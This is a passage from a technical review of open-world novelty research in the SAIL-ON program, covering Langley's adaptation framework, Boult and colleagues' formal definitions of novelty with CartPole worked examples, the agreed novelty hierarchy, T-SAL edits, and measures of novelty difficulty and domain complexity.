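Pat Langley, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, drew on Senator's presentation of SAIL-ON but started from the agent's problem. His running example is an underwater vehicle designed for shallow coastal water. It enters a region with unfamiliar kelp, aggressive predators, strong currents and water that distorts its sonar, and it has to adapt quickly enough to avoid disaster and continue its mission. Langley states the task, which he calls open-world learning,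 in terms of inputs and outputs:

- **Given:** an agent architecture that relies on expertise to operate in a range of environments.
- **Given:** expertise that is good enough for acceptable performance in that range.
- **Given:** limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made performance worse.
- **Find:** when the changes happened, and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again.

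The expertise can come from programmers or from training. Langley asks for acceptable rather than optimal performance, which suits an agent that has little time to learn. But he also asks the agent to revise its expertise, so an agent that got through the kelp by luck would not have solved the problem.

This definition is narrower than DARPA's because the change has to make performance worse. The chest with every ingredient for the pogo stick violates an assumption about where ingredients come from, but an agent that ignores it does as well as before. In *OpenMIND*, a presentation about a SAIL-ON agent, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues count such opportunities as novelties, along with impediments and changes that make no difference.

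### Performance, monitoring, diagnosis and repair

Langley thinks an agent needs four components to solve the problem. The performance component uses the agent's current expertise to perceive, plan and act. The monitoring component compares observations with expectations to detect anomalies, including those in the agent's own behavior. The diagnostic component identifies which part of the expertise is at fault, proposes causes and chooses among them. The repair component revises that part.

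Suppose the vehicle keeps veering to the right. Monitoring detects the deviation, but it could have at least two causes, a cross current or a misaligned propeller. The vehicle would need a controller that accounts for currents in the first case and a new model of the propeller in the second. It could try to tell the causes apart by switching off its motor. If it still drifts right, the current is the more likely cause. Without a diagnosis, the vehicle could correct its steering by trial and error, but the correction might fail as soon as the vehicle changed speed or direction.

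ARTUE, the goal-driven agent from the Navy simulations, has similar monitoring and diagnosis, but it responds by choosing a new goal, whereas Langley's agent changes its model. Langley notes that earlier research covers parts of what he wants. For example, model-based diagnosis finds the fault in a specific case but does not correct a general model, and transfer learning works only if someone tells the system about the change. He argues that nobody had combined the necessary abilities in one agent.

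Some agents may not need a diagnosis. Musliner and colleagues report that their agent did well with very general strategies that required no explanation of the novelty, such as removing whatever blocked its original goal. Similarly, Holder and colleagues found that characterization did not significantly improve adaptation. But an obstacle in a game is easier to remove than a current, and Langley's argument for diagnosis is stronger where a wrong guess could sink the vehicle.

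### Stable and partial change

Langley makes two assumptions that keep the problem manageable. One is that changes are reasonably stable. If the current reversed every few minutes, the vehicle's revised model would be out of date before the vehicle could use it.

His own example casts some doubt on this assumption. The vehicle has trouble because it has moved to a new region, and if it returns to the coast, its old sonar equations will be correct again. An agent that had overwritten them would have to relearn them, so it would do better to keep both sets and record where each applies.

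The other assumption is that only some aspects of the environment change. Since expertise is also modular, the agent can revise one part and keep the rest, which is much faster than learning everything again. If there are 50 possible revisions to a model, only 50 models are one revision away from the present one, but 19,600 combine three different revisions. Langley (2022) later called such changes "piecemeal" in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* and argued that they make existing expertise a reliable guide to what the new model should be.

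A small change in the world can, however, require a large change in the model. When de Blanc's agent learned quantum physics, the world had not changed, but the agent had to replace every state in its model. Langley's assumption therefore helps most when the old vocabulary is still adequate.

### Describing environments and their transformations

Saying how an environment has changed requires a way to describe environments. Langley proposes a description with four parts and a type of transformation for each part. This description is of the world itself, and the agent's model of the world may use a quite different notation.

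An environment has dimensions, each with a range of values, and fields, which are attributes that vary with place and time. The underwater vehicle moves in three dimensions through fields such as salinity, viscosity and illumination. A spatio-temporal transformation could reverse a current, so that a route that used to save power would then drain the batteries.

Structures are the things in this setting. Physical structures include individual objects and their categories. A category specifies its members' attributes, the values those attributes can take and the equations that relate them. Langley also includes mental structures, such as another agent's beliefs about who is an ally. Adding kelp is a structural transformation because it introduces a category of object that can foul the propeller.

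Processes change structures over time. Physical processes, such as falling or chemical reactions, happen whether or not any agent acts. Control processes are the effects of an agent's actions, and perceptual processes turn information about objects into an agent's perceptions. Near a volcanic vent, the vehicle might encounter a new physical process, a chemical reaction that degrades its batteries.

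Constraints determine what can happen and under what conditions. Some are physical, such as the rule that two solid objects can't be in the same place, or the temperature above which a reaction occurs. Others are the goals and social norms of other agents, which those agents may choose to ignore. A constraint transformation could lower the temperature at which the battery reaction occurs. A vehicle that had learned to protect its batteries by avoiding hot vents would then lose power in ordinary seawater too.

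Langley matches each level of DARPA's hierarchy to part of this description. Object classes and attributes are physical structures, and representations are mental structures. Interactions are physical processes, and capabilities are control processes. The environment level is the spatial setting, relations are physical constraints, and goals and context are constraints on agents.

No level in this list corresponds to perceptual processes, so it is unclear where the distorted sonar belongs. Musliner and colleagues put a transformed perception on level 3, with representations. The level for goals is ambiguous too. Langley introduces goals as preferences of the other agents in the environment, while Senator's example of capturing all the pawns changes the player's own objective. In his 2022 paper, Langley asks whether an agent should also revise its own motives when the world changes. He compares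 a drone that can no longer complete part of its mission because its rotors are damaged with an Olympic runner who injures a knee and takes up golf or coaching.

Langley left the formal language for stating transformations to later work. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) object that he described environmental change without a rigorous framework. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) raise the more basic objection that any theory that generates novelties from a defined set of transformations must be incomplete.

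When the world changes, the agent also has to revise its own model. An experimenter can add kelp to a simulator by writing a new category, but the vehicle has to form that category from what it can observe. Langley's 2022 paper suggests giving agents a few general kinds of knowledge, including concepts, maps, skills and processes, and letting them learn new instances of each. The vehicle could then define a concept of kelp by its shape and movement. It would have more trouble with the reaction near the vent if its sensors could not detect the chemicals involved.

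### Structures and processes

The order of DARPA's levels suggested a testable hypothesis to Langley. He expected agents to recover more easily from changes to structures (categories and attributes) than from changes to processes (interactions and capabilities). He also proposed that global changes would reduce performance more than local ones but that agents would recover from them faster. Thicker water, for example, hurts performance more because it affects everything the vehicle does, but every movement also gives the vehicle more data about the change.

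Langley warned that such claims mean little until researchers specify a task. For example, changes to the landscape's color and to the density of objects are both structural. If a vehicle's task is to collect the objects, the new color may have no effect, but the new density may alter what happens when the vehicle tries to lift them.

Langley offered no argument for the first hypothesis beyond DARPA's tentative ranking, and the crafting game gives some reason to doubt it. A new stick recipe changes a process, but the agent can repair its model by replacing one number. Fire gives the crafting table a new attribute, which is a structural change, but it stopped all four of Goel and colleagues' agents. This suggests that whether the agent already has terms for the change may matter more than whether the change affects a structure or a process. The comparison is imperfect because the fire also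 adds a new interaction with water. Testing Langley's hypothesis would require changes that affect only structures or only processes, and there may be few of these in a world where objects matter mostly for what they do.

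## The formal framework of world, observation and agent novelty

Langley starts from the ways an environment can change, whereas Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define a test for whether a situation is novel, however it came about. The paper, the conference version of the 2020 preprint, opens with cases that are hard to classify: a visible change that doesn't affect the agent's performance, a change that hurts performance but that the agent can't perceive, and a random sensor error that puts the agent in an unexpected state while the world stays the same. They answer that novelty can occur separately in the world, in the agent's observations and in the agent itself, and they define each kind.

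They call this an implicit theory, by analogy with geometry. The equation x² + y² = 1 can be used to test whether a point lies on a circle, but it does not give a procedure for drawing one. A constructive theory, such as Langley's, produces novelties by applying transformations to a known environment.

### The world, the observations and the agent

The framework represents the state of the world at time t as a list of numbers, wₜ, from a set W of allowed world states. The agent has access to wₜ only through an observation, xₜ = P(wₜ), where P is the perceptual operator. P covers the sensors and any processing that happens before the data reach the agent, and it usually discards much of the world state. The distorted sonar of Langley's underwater vehicle, which fit no obvious level in DARPA's hierarchy, is part of P.

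The agent has an internal state s. At each step, a state recognition function f takes the new observation and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action:

f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁) = (sₜ, aₜ).

For an image classifier, the action is the label it outputs. A transition function T, which may include some randomness, gives the next world state, T(wₜ, aₜ). The set N contains the internal states in which the agent judges the world to be novel. An agent with no mechanism for detecting novelty has an empty N.

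The remaining parts lie outside the agent. The experience tensor Eₜ records every world state the agent has been through up to time t. It belongs to an oracle, an observer with full access to the world. In an experiment, the oracle is whoever designed the test. Since Eₜ is not the agent's memory, planks don't become novel when the agent forgets what they look like.

This differs from DARPA's definition, in which a novelty violates an assumption in the agent's model. If programmers include fire in a crafting agent's model before it has encountered any, the first burning table it encounters violates no assumption but is still unlike everything in Eₜ. Conversely, if an agent's model has always contained the wrong recipe for sticks, crafting them violates an assumption every time, even though the recipe isn't new. The definitions mostly agree in practice because an agent's model usually reflects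 its experience.

Two dissimilarity functions measure how much two world states differ for the purposes of a task. D_w compares the states themselves, and D_o compares what the agent could observe of them. Both can be zero for states that differ only in ways that don't matter to the task. They don't have to be distance metrics, so the dissimilarity from w to w′ can differ from the dissimilarity from w′ to w. Each function has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o, above which a difference counts as novel.

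### The three definitions

A new world state w′ is a world novelty if it is far enough from everything the agent has been through:

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, over all w in Eₜ₋₁.

It is an observation novelty if the same is true of what the agent could observe:

min D_o(w, w′) > δ_o, over all w in Eₜ₋₁.

Because of the minimum, only the most similar past state matters. Suppose an agent has experienced worlds where its push has a force of 10 or 12, D_w is the difference in force, and the threshold is 1. A force of 12.5 is not novel because it is 0.5 away from 12. A force of 15 is novel only the first time the agent experiences it.

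D_o can also compare successions of states. Under the changed stick recipe, two planks turn into one stick, a succession the agent has never observed.

Finally, an observation x is an agent novelty if f puts the agent in a state that belongs to N, or if the agent can't match x to any of its internal states. An input that the agent matches to the wrong state doesn't count, because agent novelty describes the agent's own judgment. If a classifier labels a raccoon "dog", it has matched the raccoon to its state for dogs, so the raccoon is not an agent novelty, however unlike the training data it is. If wrong matches counted, the definition wouldn't distinguish an agent that missed a novelty from one that detected it, and ordinary mistakes about familiar dogs would count as novelties too.

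The definition works less well for an agent that crashes. Boult and colleagues mention a "crash" state as one possible result of an unexpected observation. An agent that crashes because it can't process a picture has failed to match the picture to any normal state, so it seems to count as detecting the novelty.

### Subtypes

The framework defines subtypes by combining the three kinds of novelty with regret, which measures how much the agent loses by not taking the best action. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs et al., 2021) applies these subtypes to a system that transcribes handwritten pages and identifies the writers. Most of the examples below follow that paper's.

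| Subtype | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty all occur | A page contains an unfamiliar character, and the system flags it |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | The paper has an unusual microscopic composition that the camera can't capture |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | Camera noise makes a familiar kind of page look new |
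| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | A new writer's hand resembles a known writer's, and the system names the known writer |
| Managed | World novelty with minimal regret | The text is in a new language with familiar letters, and the transcription stays accurate |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | The system keeps reading a stain as a letter, although the stain has no bearing on the text |

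The subtypes overlap. For example, a novelty is both ignored and managed if the agent fails to notice it but performs well anyway. Three yes-or-no questions about novelty and two about regret give 32 combinations. In half of these, the answers to the two regret questions differ, so the novelty counts as a nuisance.

Faux novelty covers two different faults. A noisy camera can create an observation novelty for a system that otherwise works correctly, and a poor classifier can report a novelty in a clear picture. Whether a novelty counts as faux also depends on whether the framework treats the camera as part of the world. In the preprint, Boult and colleagues let P itself change over time, so a failing camera does not change the world. The 2021 version stores the hardware's settings in the world state, so a failing camera does change the world, and whether its pictures are faux or real novelties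 depends on whether D_w takes those settings into account.

### The CartPole example

CartPole is a standard control problem in which the agent must keep a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds. The agent fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center. The world state includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the force of the agent's push (normally 10) and any sideways force on the cart (normally 0). P passes on only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

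The simplest dissimilarity would be the straight-line distance between two world states, but that depends on the units of measurement, and it would count an ordinary difference in starting tilt as a difference between worlds. Boult and colleagues instead compare how two worlds behave from the same starting point:

D_o(w, w′) = E[(P(T(M(w, x′ₜ), a*ₜ)) − P(T(M(w′, x′ₜ), a*ₜ)))²].

Here x′ₜ is an observation made in the second world, w′. The function M sets a world's visible state to match that observation but leaves its hidden properties, such as gravity, unchanged. The action a*ₜ is what an agent optimal in the first world would choose. T runs each world forward by one step, and P extracts the four visible numbers. E averages the squared difference over time and starting positions.

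The result is the prediction error of an agent that has mastered w and now acts in w′. It is zero if both states come from the same world. It is asymmetric because swapping the worlds would put an agent trained in the changed world into the ordinary one, where it would choose different actions and pass through different states.

In the standard CartPole equations, with the pole upright and everything at rest, a push of 10 to the right changes the cart's velocity by 0.195 and the pole's angular velocity by −0.293 in one step. If the push is 15, the changes are 0.293 and −0.439. This state then contributes about 0.098² + 0.146², or 0.031, to the average. The units still affect the result because the formula adds a squared velocity to a squared angular velocity. Measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians would make the second term about 3,300 times larger. The dissimilarity also depends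 on the agent that supplies the actions, which is a problem in domains where nobody has an optimal agent.

Boult and colleagues tested an agent that looks one step ahead, predicting the result of each push and picking the one that brings a weighted sum of the angle and angular velocity closest to zero. The agent is non-adaptive, so it always predicts with the values of the original world. As expected, its prediction errors grew as the push force or the sideways force moved away from those values. But the researchers were surprised that its score stayed the same over a wide range of push forces, and also when they changed gravity or the pole's length.

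Simple algebra explains the result for the push. Let A be the weighted sum that the agent predicts if it doesn't push, positive when the pole leans right, and let B be how much a push changes that sum. Pushing the cart right tips the pole left, so the agent compares |A − B| for a right push with |A + B| for a left push. The value for the right push is smaller whenever A is positive, whatever the size of B. An agent with the wrong push force therefore mispredicts the outcome of both actions but still chooses the better one. This fails only when the push is too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately throws the pole past the limit.

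A sideways force changes A as well. If a steady force moves the cart to the right, a pole that the agent believes is balanced is about to fall to the left, and the agent should push left even though its model gives it no reason to. Its score falls as the force increases. If the force exceeds 10, it is stronger than the agent's push, and no agent can keep the pole up.

Prediction error alone would not distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one. At the upright starting state, a sideways force of 5 also turns a push of 10 into a total of 15, so it contributes the same 0.031 as the stronger push.

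### What zero regret means

To distinguish them, the framework uses regret, the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action:

R_o(xₜ, aₜ) = ℓ(xₜ, aₜ) − ℓ(xₜ, a*ₜ).

In this formula, a*ₜ is the best action in the world the agent is actually in. The loss ℓ in CartPole is 1 if the pole or cart goes past its limit and 0 otherwise. To test whether a novelty matters, Boult and colleagues take an agent that is optimal in the old world and calculate its regret in the new world. If the regret is positive, the agent could improve by learning about the change. If it is zero, they say, the novelty doesn't affect performance and the agent can ignore it. The changed push force is therefore a managed novelty, either unanimous or ignored depending on whether the agent reports it.

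A change can be harmful even when regret is zero. Suppose the sideways force is 12. Once the pole is certain to fall whichever way the agent pushes, both losses are 1 and the regret is zero, but the agent has failed its task. Zero regret means that a different action would not have helped. Knowing this helps an agent decide whether to learn, but anyone deciding whether to keep a machine in service needs to know the loss itself.

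Regret can also be positive when performance hasn't dropped. For example, the NovelGym agents that ignored the chest of ingredients could have finished sooner. They have regret if the loss counts the steps taken, but not if it counts only failures to make a pogo stick. With a suitable loss function, the framework can therefore include the missed opportunities that Langley's definition leaves out.

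Observation regret compares the agent with the best that anyone could do using the same observations, whereas world regret requires the oracle's knowledge. The two differ when something hidden affects the outcome. Boult and colleagues imagine an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. An agent could make the best possible use of its four numbers and still do worse than someone who could see the pendulum.

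Scoring rules can have the same effect. If a second, invisible cart does not affect the first, a change to the second cart's pole is an imperceptible and managed novelty. But if the evaluators also give marks for detecting novelties, world regret depends on detection and the change becomes a nuisance, because the agent loses marks for missing something it could not observe. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such novelties or allow for them in the scoring.

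### Choosing the functions and thresholds

The definitions can be applied only after someone supplies the dissimilarity functions and thresholds. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of methods for recognizing human actions in video, argues that the framework gives practitioners no concrete answer to the question "What is a novel class?" In soccer, for example, kicking to score is quite different from kicking to pass. Whether a pass is novel to a system that has seen only shots at goal depends on a dissimilarity function that the system's designers have to write.

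Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) later made a similar criticism in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*. They call the original framework a nice start but say that it was not operational or precise and ignored uncertainty. Comparing every new state with every past one takes too much computation, and the 2021 paper did not explain how to set a threshold. The 2022 paper adds a dissimilarity measure that the agent can calculate itself, and derives the measure's threshold δ_a from data.

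Their test is a three-dimensional CartPole in which balls move around a walled arena and can hit the cart. The agent first goes through 3,000 normal trials and records 64 quantities, such as positions, speeds and its own prediction errors. For each quantity, it fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the 100 most extreme results. The reasoning is that the threshold should depend on how far normal variation reaches and not on what is typical. For a chosen probability p, the threshold is

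δ_a = μ + σ(−ln(1 − p))^(1/ξ),

where μ, σ and ξ are the location, scale and shape of the fitted curve. If these are 0, 1 and 2, a probability of 0.99 gives a threshold of about 2.15.

A team at another organization designed the novelties and kept them secret. The 360 runs were divided equally among four kinds of novelty. The Weibull agent detected every change to the balls themselves and to how they acted, with no false alarms. A version that assumed a normal distribution raised false alarms in 28% and 23% of these runs. However, the Weibull agent detected only 3% of the novelties in relations and 1% of those in interactions.

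Most of the missed changes had little effect on the pole, so the researchers classified them as nuisance novelties, defined statistically as those where the agent's regret stays within two standard deviations of its normal level but world regret does not. They had also misjudged the evaluators' categories. They expected "interaction" to mean balls hitting the cart, but later suspected that it meant balls affecting one another, which the agent could not track because it merged the data for all the balls.

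Detection did not always help with the task either. When the balls' actions changed, for instance when they began to attack the cart, the agent kept the pole up for 47% of the available time, compared with 48% for the baseline agent, which had no mechanism for novelty. This was probably because neither agent could dodge a ball aimed at the cart.

In 2024 Terrance Boult and Walter Scheirer edited a book on the framework, written by members of SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group. It covers both versions of CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. Each of these chapters defines its own dissimilarity and regret functions, then tests the predictions that follow. The 2021 paper had already predicted that novelties are harder to handle when D_w and D_o disagree. The book's preface recommends theories matched to specific domains, and Prijatelj and colleagues say that a universal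 theory of novelty is impossible. The framework is therefore "unifying" in the sense that the chapters share a template, but researchers still have to make the hard decisions about what matters in each domain.

### Whether constructive theories must be incomplete

Boult and colleagues argue that implicit theories are preferable because any constructive theory "must be incomplete". They reason that a set of defined worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them make up a closed world. A set is enumerable if its members can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.

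Read literally, the argument is correct but proves little. Gravity in CartPole can take any value in a continuous range, and no list can contain every number in such a range, so any list of worlds must omit some. But a list of fractions can include values arbitrarily close to every number in the range, and no experiment could detect the remaining difference. Computer programs can also be listed, since each is a finite string of symbols. A list of all programs would include every simulator a SAIL-ON team could write, along with every novelty in it. It also isn't clear that Langley's theory meets the premise, because his transformations can alter continuous quantities such as the strength of a current.

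The argument is stronger as a criticism of actual novelty generators. Designers write transformations for the things they have thought of rather than running through all possible programs, almost all of which would be useless. A generator that can change only ores, recipes and distances will never produce a burning crafting table. But that limit comes from the designers' vocabulary, and it would remain even if the generator could produce uncountably many recipes.

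Constructive and implicit theories can also work together, as Boult and colleagues accept. In NovelGym, Goel and colleagues define a transformation as a function that turns one environment into another, and they can chain several together. Whether the result is a novelty depends on the agent. Flipping the room's layout creates a novelty for an agent that relies on a particular layout, but perhaps not for one that navigates by measuring distances. Molineaux and colleagues object to relative definitions like this because two agents with different experience never face the "same" novelty, which makes comparison difficult.

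### The oracle's own closed world

Much the same objection applies to the framework's set of allowed world states, W, because an oracle has to decide in advance what it contains. CartPole's world state has numbers for gravity and the length of the pole, but none for how far the pole bends. If the pole started to bend, D_w could not register the change, because both worlds would have the same description. The oracle could add another number afterwards, but someone using a constructive theory could just as easily add another transformation. Boult and colleagues note that the world may change outside all assumptions, including the oracle's.

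An implicit theory has two advantages. It applies to any combination of values in W, including those that nobody knows how to produce, and agent novelty doesn't require the oracle to have a description of the change. For example, an agent could report that the bending pole fits nothing it knows, even though the oracle's records showed no novelty. The framework would classify that report as faux novelty, which is a good reason not to treat the oracle's judgment as final.

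For this to work, the change must show up in the observations. A camera image can show almost anything visible, including things its designers never considered, but the bending would appear in CartPole's four numbers only as an unexplained prediction error. The agent must also treat the difference as important. Boult and colleagues warn against fixing in advance what matters to a task, because novel states may affect it in unpredictable ways, but someone still has to write the dissimilarity functions before the test.

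Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, reduce the three spaces to one general space, which a theorist can copy and connect as needed. An event is novel if it is not in the set of events known at that moment. They also define when a predictor can discover that all its hypotheses are wrong. The predictor tests each hypothesis against the observations, and if it can reject them all, the true explanation must lie outside the set.

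Suppose a predictor has two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it lands heads 90% of the time. If it gets 10 heads in 100 flips, it can reject both with near certainty. It needs a new hypothesis, and it already has the terms to form one. But if the coin lands on its edge, the predictor has no term for the outcome. Prijatelj and colleagues add a symbol, "?", that stands for any unknown observation. This lets the predictor record that something unfamiliar happened, but it would record the same symbol if a bird carried off the coin, so the symbol doesn't distinguish one unknown observation from another.

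They claim that one space is enough to measure novelty only "as long as the space and measure capture the novelty of interest". This condition brings back the original difficulty, because the theorist must choose a space that can represent things nobody has foreseen.

### Langley's case for inductive bias

In his 2022 paper, Langley argues that an agent's learning should be restricted even if anything can happen in an open world. He remarks that the phrase "open-world learning" has led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained, which he calls unrealistic and a mistake in logic. Learning is a search through possible models, and it needs an inductive bias, meaning some restriction on which models the learner considers or the order in which it tries them. A learner with a stronger bias usually needs fewer examples, which matters because an agent has very few just after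 a sudden change.

Assuming that a rule has a simple form can greatly reduce the number of tests an agent needs. Suppose crafting now works only under certain conditions, and a situation has ten properties, each either present or absent, which makes 1,024 possible situations. An agent that allows for any rule has to try every one, because the result in one situation implies nothing about the others. If the agent instead assumes that the rule is a simple list of requirements, such as "the table is dry and the agent holds nothing", then after one success it can find out which properties matter with ten more tests, changing one property at a time.

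However, the agent can't learn a rule outside its restricted set. For example, if crafting works when the table is dry or the agent wears gloves, no simple list of requirements is correct. Neither agent can learn anything about fire if being on fire is not among the ten properties.

Langley looks for a suitable bias in cognitive architectures, which are theories of the parts of a mind that stay the same from task to task, such as its memories and the form of its knowledge. Well-known architectures such as Soar and ACT-R restrict how an agent learns but put few limits on what it learns. He finds this guidance too weak, so he proposes building in general kinds of knowledge, such as concepts and skills. He considers these ambiguous without mechanisms for using them, so a theory must also specify how the agent recognizes objects and places, simulates processes and carries out its skills. When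 an observation conflicts with a prediction, the agent looks for a revised model made of the same kinds of knowledge.

This restricts the agent's hypotheses, not the world, so it is compatible with Boult and colleagues' position. An agent can use a very broad test to detect that something is wrong and a much narrower search to work out what to do. The approach is risky but reasonable for a robot in a physical environment, where most surprises involve objects, places and processes. Langley's paper reports no experiments, so how strong a bias an agent needs remains an open question.

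His suggestion that agents might revise their own motives is harder to reconcile with the framework, whose dissimilarity and regret functions all refer to a fixed task. If the aim in chess became capturing all the pawns, as in Senator's example, an agent that kept playing excellent ordinary chess would still have low regret on the old task. The oracle can avoid this by including the current aim in the world state, but only if somebody outside the agent decides what the aim is. Langley acknowledges that evaluators would have no external measure of success for an agent that sets its own aims, and that such an agent might assign a high value to every situation. He suggests allowing only gradual changes of motive, though he thinks other constraints might be necessary.

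## Classifying novelties and measuring their difficulty

The SAIL-ON teams eventually agreed on a classification of novelties, and several researchers tried to measure how difficult novelties are. Holder and colleagues give the final hierarchy with examples from chess:

| Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| **Single entities** | | |
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
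| Agents | Things with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The behavior of external agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| **Multiple entities** | | |
| Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behavior that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own |
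| **Complex phenomena** | | |
| Environment | Elements that don't depend on any specific entity | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | The objectives of external agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly chooses | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The 2019 draft had separate levels for object classes, object attributes and representations, but in the final version every type can have new classes, attributes or representations. Agents have their own type. The draft's capabilities level became the actions type, which covers only agents other than the one being tested. Events replaced context. The environment type was called "rules" for a time, and *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) defines rules as global constraints on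 all entities.

The order of the types also lost most of its meaning. Molineaux and colleagues write that the word "hierarchy" remains for historical reasons and that novelties of any type can vary in difficulty, although later types may require more sophisticated models. The teams labeled difficulty separately as easy, medium or hard.

### Whose goals change

The definition of goals refers to external agents, meaning the other agents in the environment. A chess opponent who starts to play for a draw would fit this definition well. The published example fits only partly, because its new winning condition changes the objective for both players.

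If the opponent plays for a draw, the agent can still aim for checkmate, but under the new winning condition checkmate would be the wrong goal. The program's guidance, which Molineaux and colleagues reproduce, allows changes to the tested agent's own goal when a teammate in the environment communicates them, but the chess example includes no teammate or message.

### Novelty as an edit to a description

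The teams that generated novelties applied the definitions differently, so Molineaux and colleagues tried to make the definitions exact. They describe an environment in two parts, written in T-SAL, a language similar to the planning language PDDL. The domain, d, contains the types of object, their properties and relations, the available actions, and the events and processes that happen without anyone choosing them. The scenario generator, g, produces starting situations and contains the formula for scoring performance.

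An environment consists of a domain d and a scenario generator g, and a transformation is an edit to either one. Applying a sequence of transformations to (d, g) gives a new environment (d′, g′). The novelty is the difference between the two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. There are 30 kinds of edit to the domain, such as adding a type or removing a precondition, and fewer kinds of edit to the scenario generator.

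One of their examples limits how much an agent can push the cart in CartPole. It takes four edits:

1. Add a property, push-budget, that gives every agent a number.
2. Add a precondition to the push action: the agent's budget must be greater than the force of the push.
3. Add an effect to the push action: the budget falls by the force of the push.
4. Add a rule to the scenario generator: every agent starts with a budget of 100.

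With a force of 1, the example's default, the agent can push 99 times before it has to stop, because its remaining budget of 1 no longer exceeds the force. If it pushed every 0.02 seconds, as in standard CartPole, it would run out of pushes in about two seconds. An agent with the old model could observe that pushing had stopped working, but its model would have no term for the budget.

The first edit makes this hard because it adds to the vocabulary. The same kind of edit could produce the burning crafting table by adding a property for being on fire, a precondition that the table is not on fire, and an action that puts the fire out. A generator that uses T-SAL can therefore go beyond the terms of the original game, which partly answers Boult and colleagues' objection to constructive theories.

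The list of edits also distinguishes novelties that add a term from those that only change how existing terms are used, which the eight types don't do. For example, a new type of block and a doubling of the blocks' starting speed can both be object novelties.

Molineaux and colleagues give a logical test for each type of novelty. An object novelty, for instance, must involve a new type or property, or a new distribution of starting values. It must also affect what happens or how the agent scores, so a new color with no consequences does not count.

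The tests don't always match the definitions. Molineaux and colleagues list the push budget under actions, but their test for actions requires that the tested agent cannot perform the changed action, and in CartPole it can. The budget seems to pass the test for agents instead, because it gives agents a new property that limits what they can do. The test for goals only checks whether the scoring formula has changed, so the chess example passes but the opponent who plays for a draw does not, because the scoring is unchanged.

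The classification of the changed stick recipe depends on how the description is worded. A recipe that takes three planks instead of two appears to pass none of the eight tests if the description only counts the planks in the inventory, but it is an interaction novelty if the description records planks as a relation between an agent and an item. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can change a novelty's type, and that T-SAL cannot describe what an agent observes. The classification therefore still does not cover the distorted sonar of Langley's underwater vehicle.

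### Representation edit distance

A classification does not say how difficult a novelty is. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes to measure difficulty by how much an agent has to edit its model. The distance compares the shortest adequate model after the novelty with the best model the agent could have learned in training. If C is the length of a compressed model in bits, one version of the formula is

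RED = (C_after − C_before) / C_after.

The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, so Alspector suggests approximating it with ordinary compression software.

Suppose the crafting agent's model takes 1,000 bits, and a model that also covers fire and water takes 1,250. The distance is 250/1,250, or 0.2. But if the stick recipe changes from two planks to three, the new model is as long as the old one, so the distance is zero even though the old model is wrong.

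Alspector presents subtraction as only one possible way to count the edits. Another formula in the paper, the normalized compression distance, avoids this problem by compressing the two models together:

NCD = (Z(xy) − min(Z(x), Z(y))) / max(Z(x), Z(y)).

Here Z(x) and Z(y) are the compressed lengths of the two models, and Z(xy) is the compressed length of both placed end to end. If each recipe model compresses to 1,000 bits and the two together compress to 1,010, the distance is 0.01.

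Even a perfect count of edits would measure only how much an agent has to learn, and a small amount of information can be hard to discover. For example, if a chest in the crafting game has a four-digit lock, the code adds only about 13 bits to the agent's model, but an agent that guesses will need about 5,000 attempts on average.

The distance also depends on the task. Alspector uses the example of the new coronavirus in 2020. Knowing that it was an infectious disease was enough to recommend quarantine and handwashing to slow the spread, but developing a vaccine required knowing its molecular structure, which meant adding far more to one's model.

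Alspector did not test the measure but called for experiments. Using it for prediction is awkward because the formula requires the model the agent should end up with. An experimenter who designed the novelty can write that model, but in a real open world nobody has it until someone has solved the problem.

### Domain complexity

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with the environment instead of the novelty. It uses "complexity" to describe the space of possibilities and "difficulty" for the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. Some complexity is intrinsic to the environment and the task, and some is extrinsic, meaning it depends on the agent's skills. The researchers hoped that measuring complexity would help predict difficulty.

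They estimate complexity with three kinds of measure. Dimensionality is the size of the space, sparsity concerns how rare successful strategies are, and diversity is how varied the relevant information is. To calculate the dimensionality of CartPole, they divide the cart's position and the pole's angle into 100 values each, and the two velocities into 10 values each. This gives

100 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 10⁶ states,

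and the base-10 logarithm gives a complexity of 6. The three-dimensional version with one ball scores 24. These figures depend on how finely the researchers divide each quantity. With 1,000 cart positions instead of 100, ordinary CartPole would score 7, although the task would be the same.

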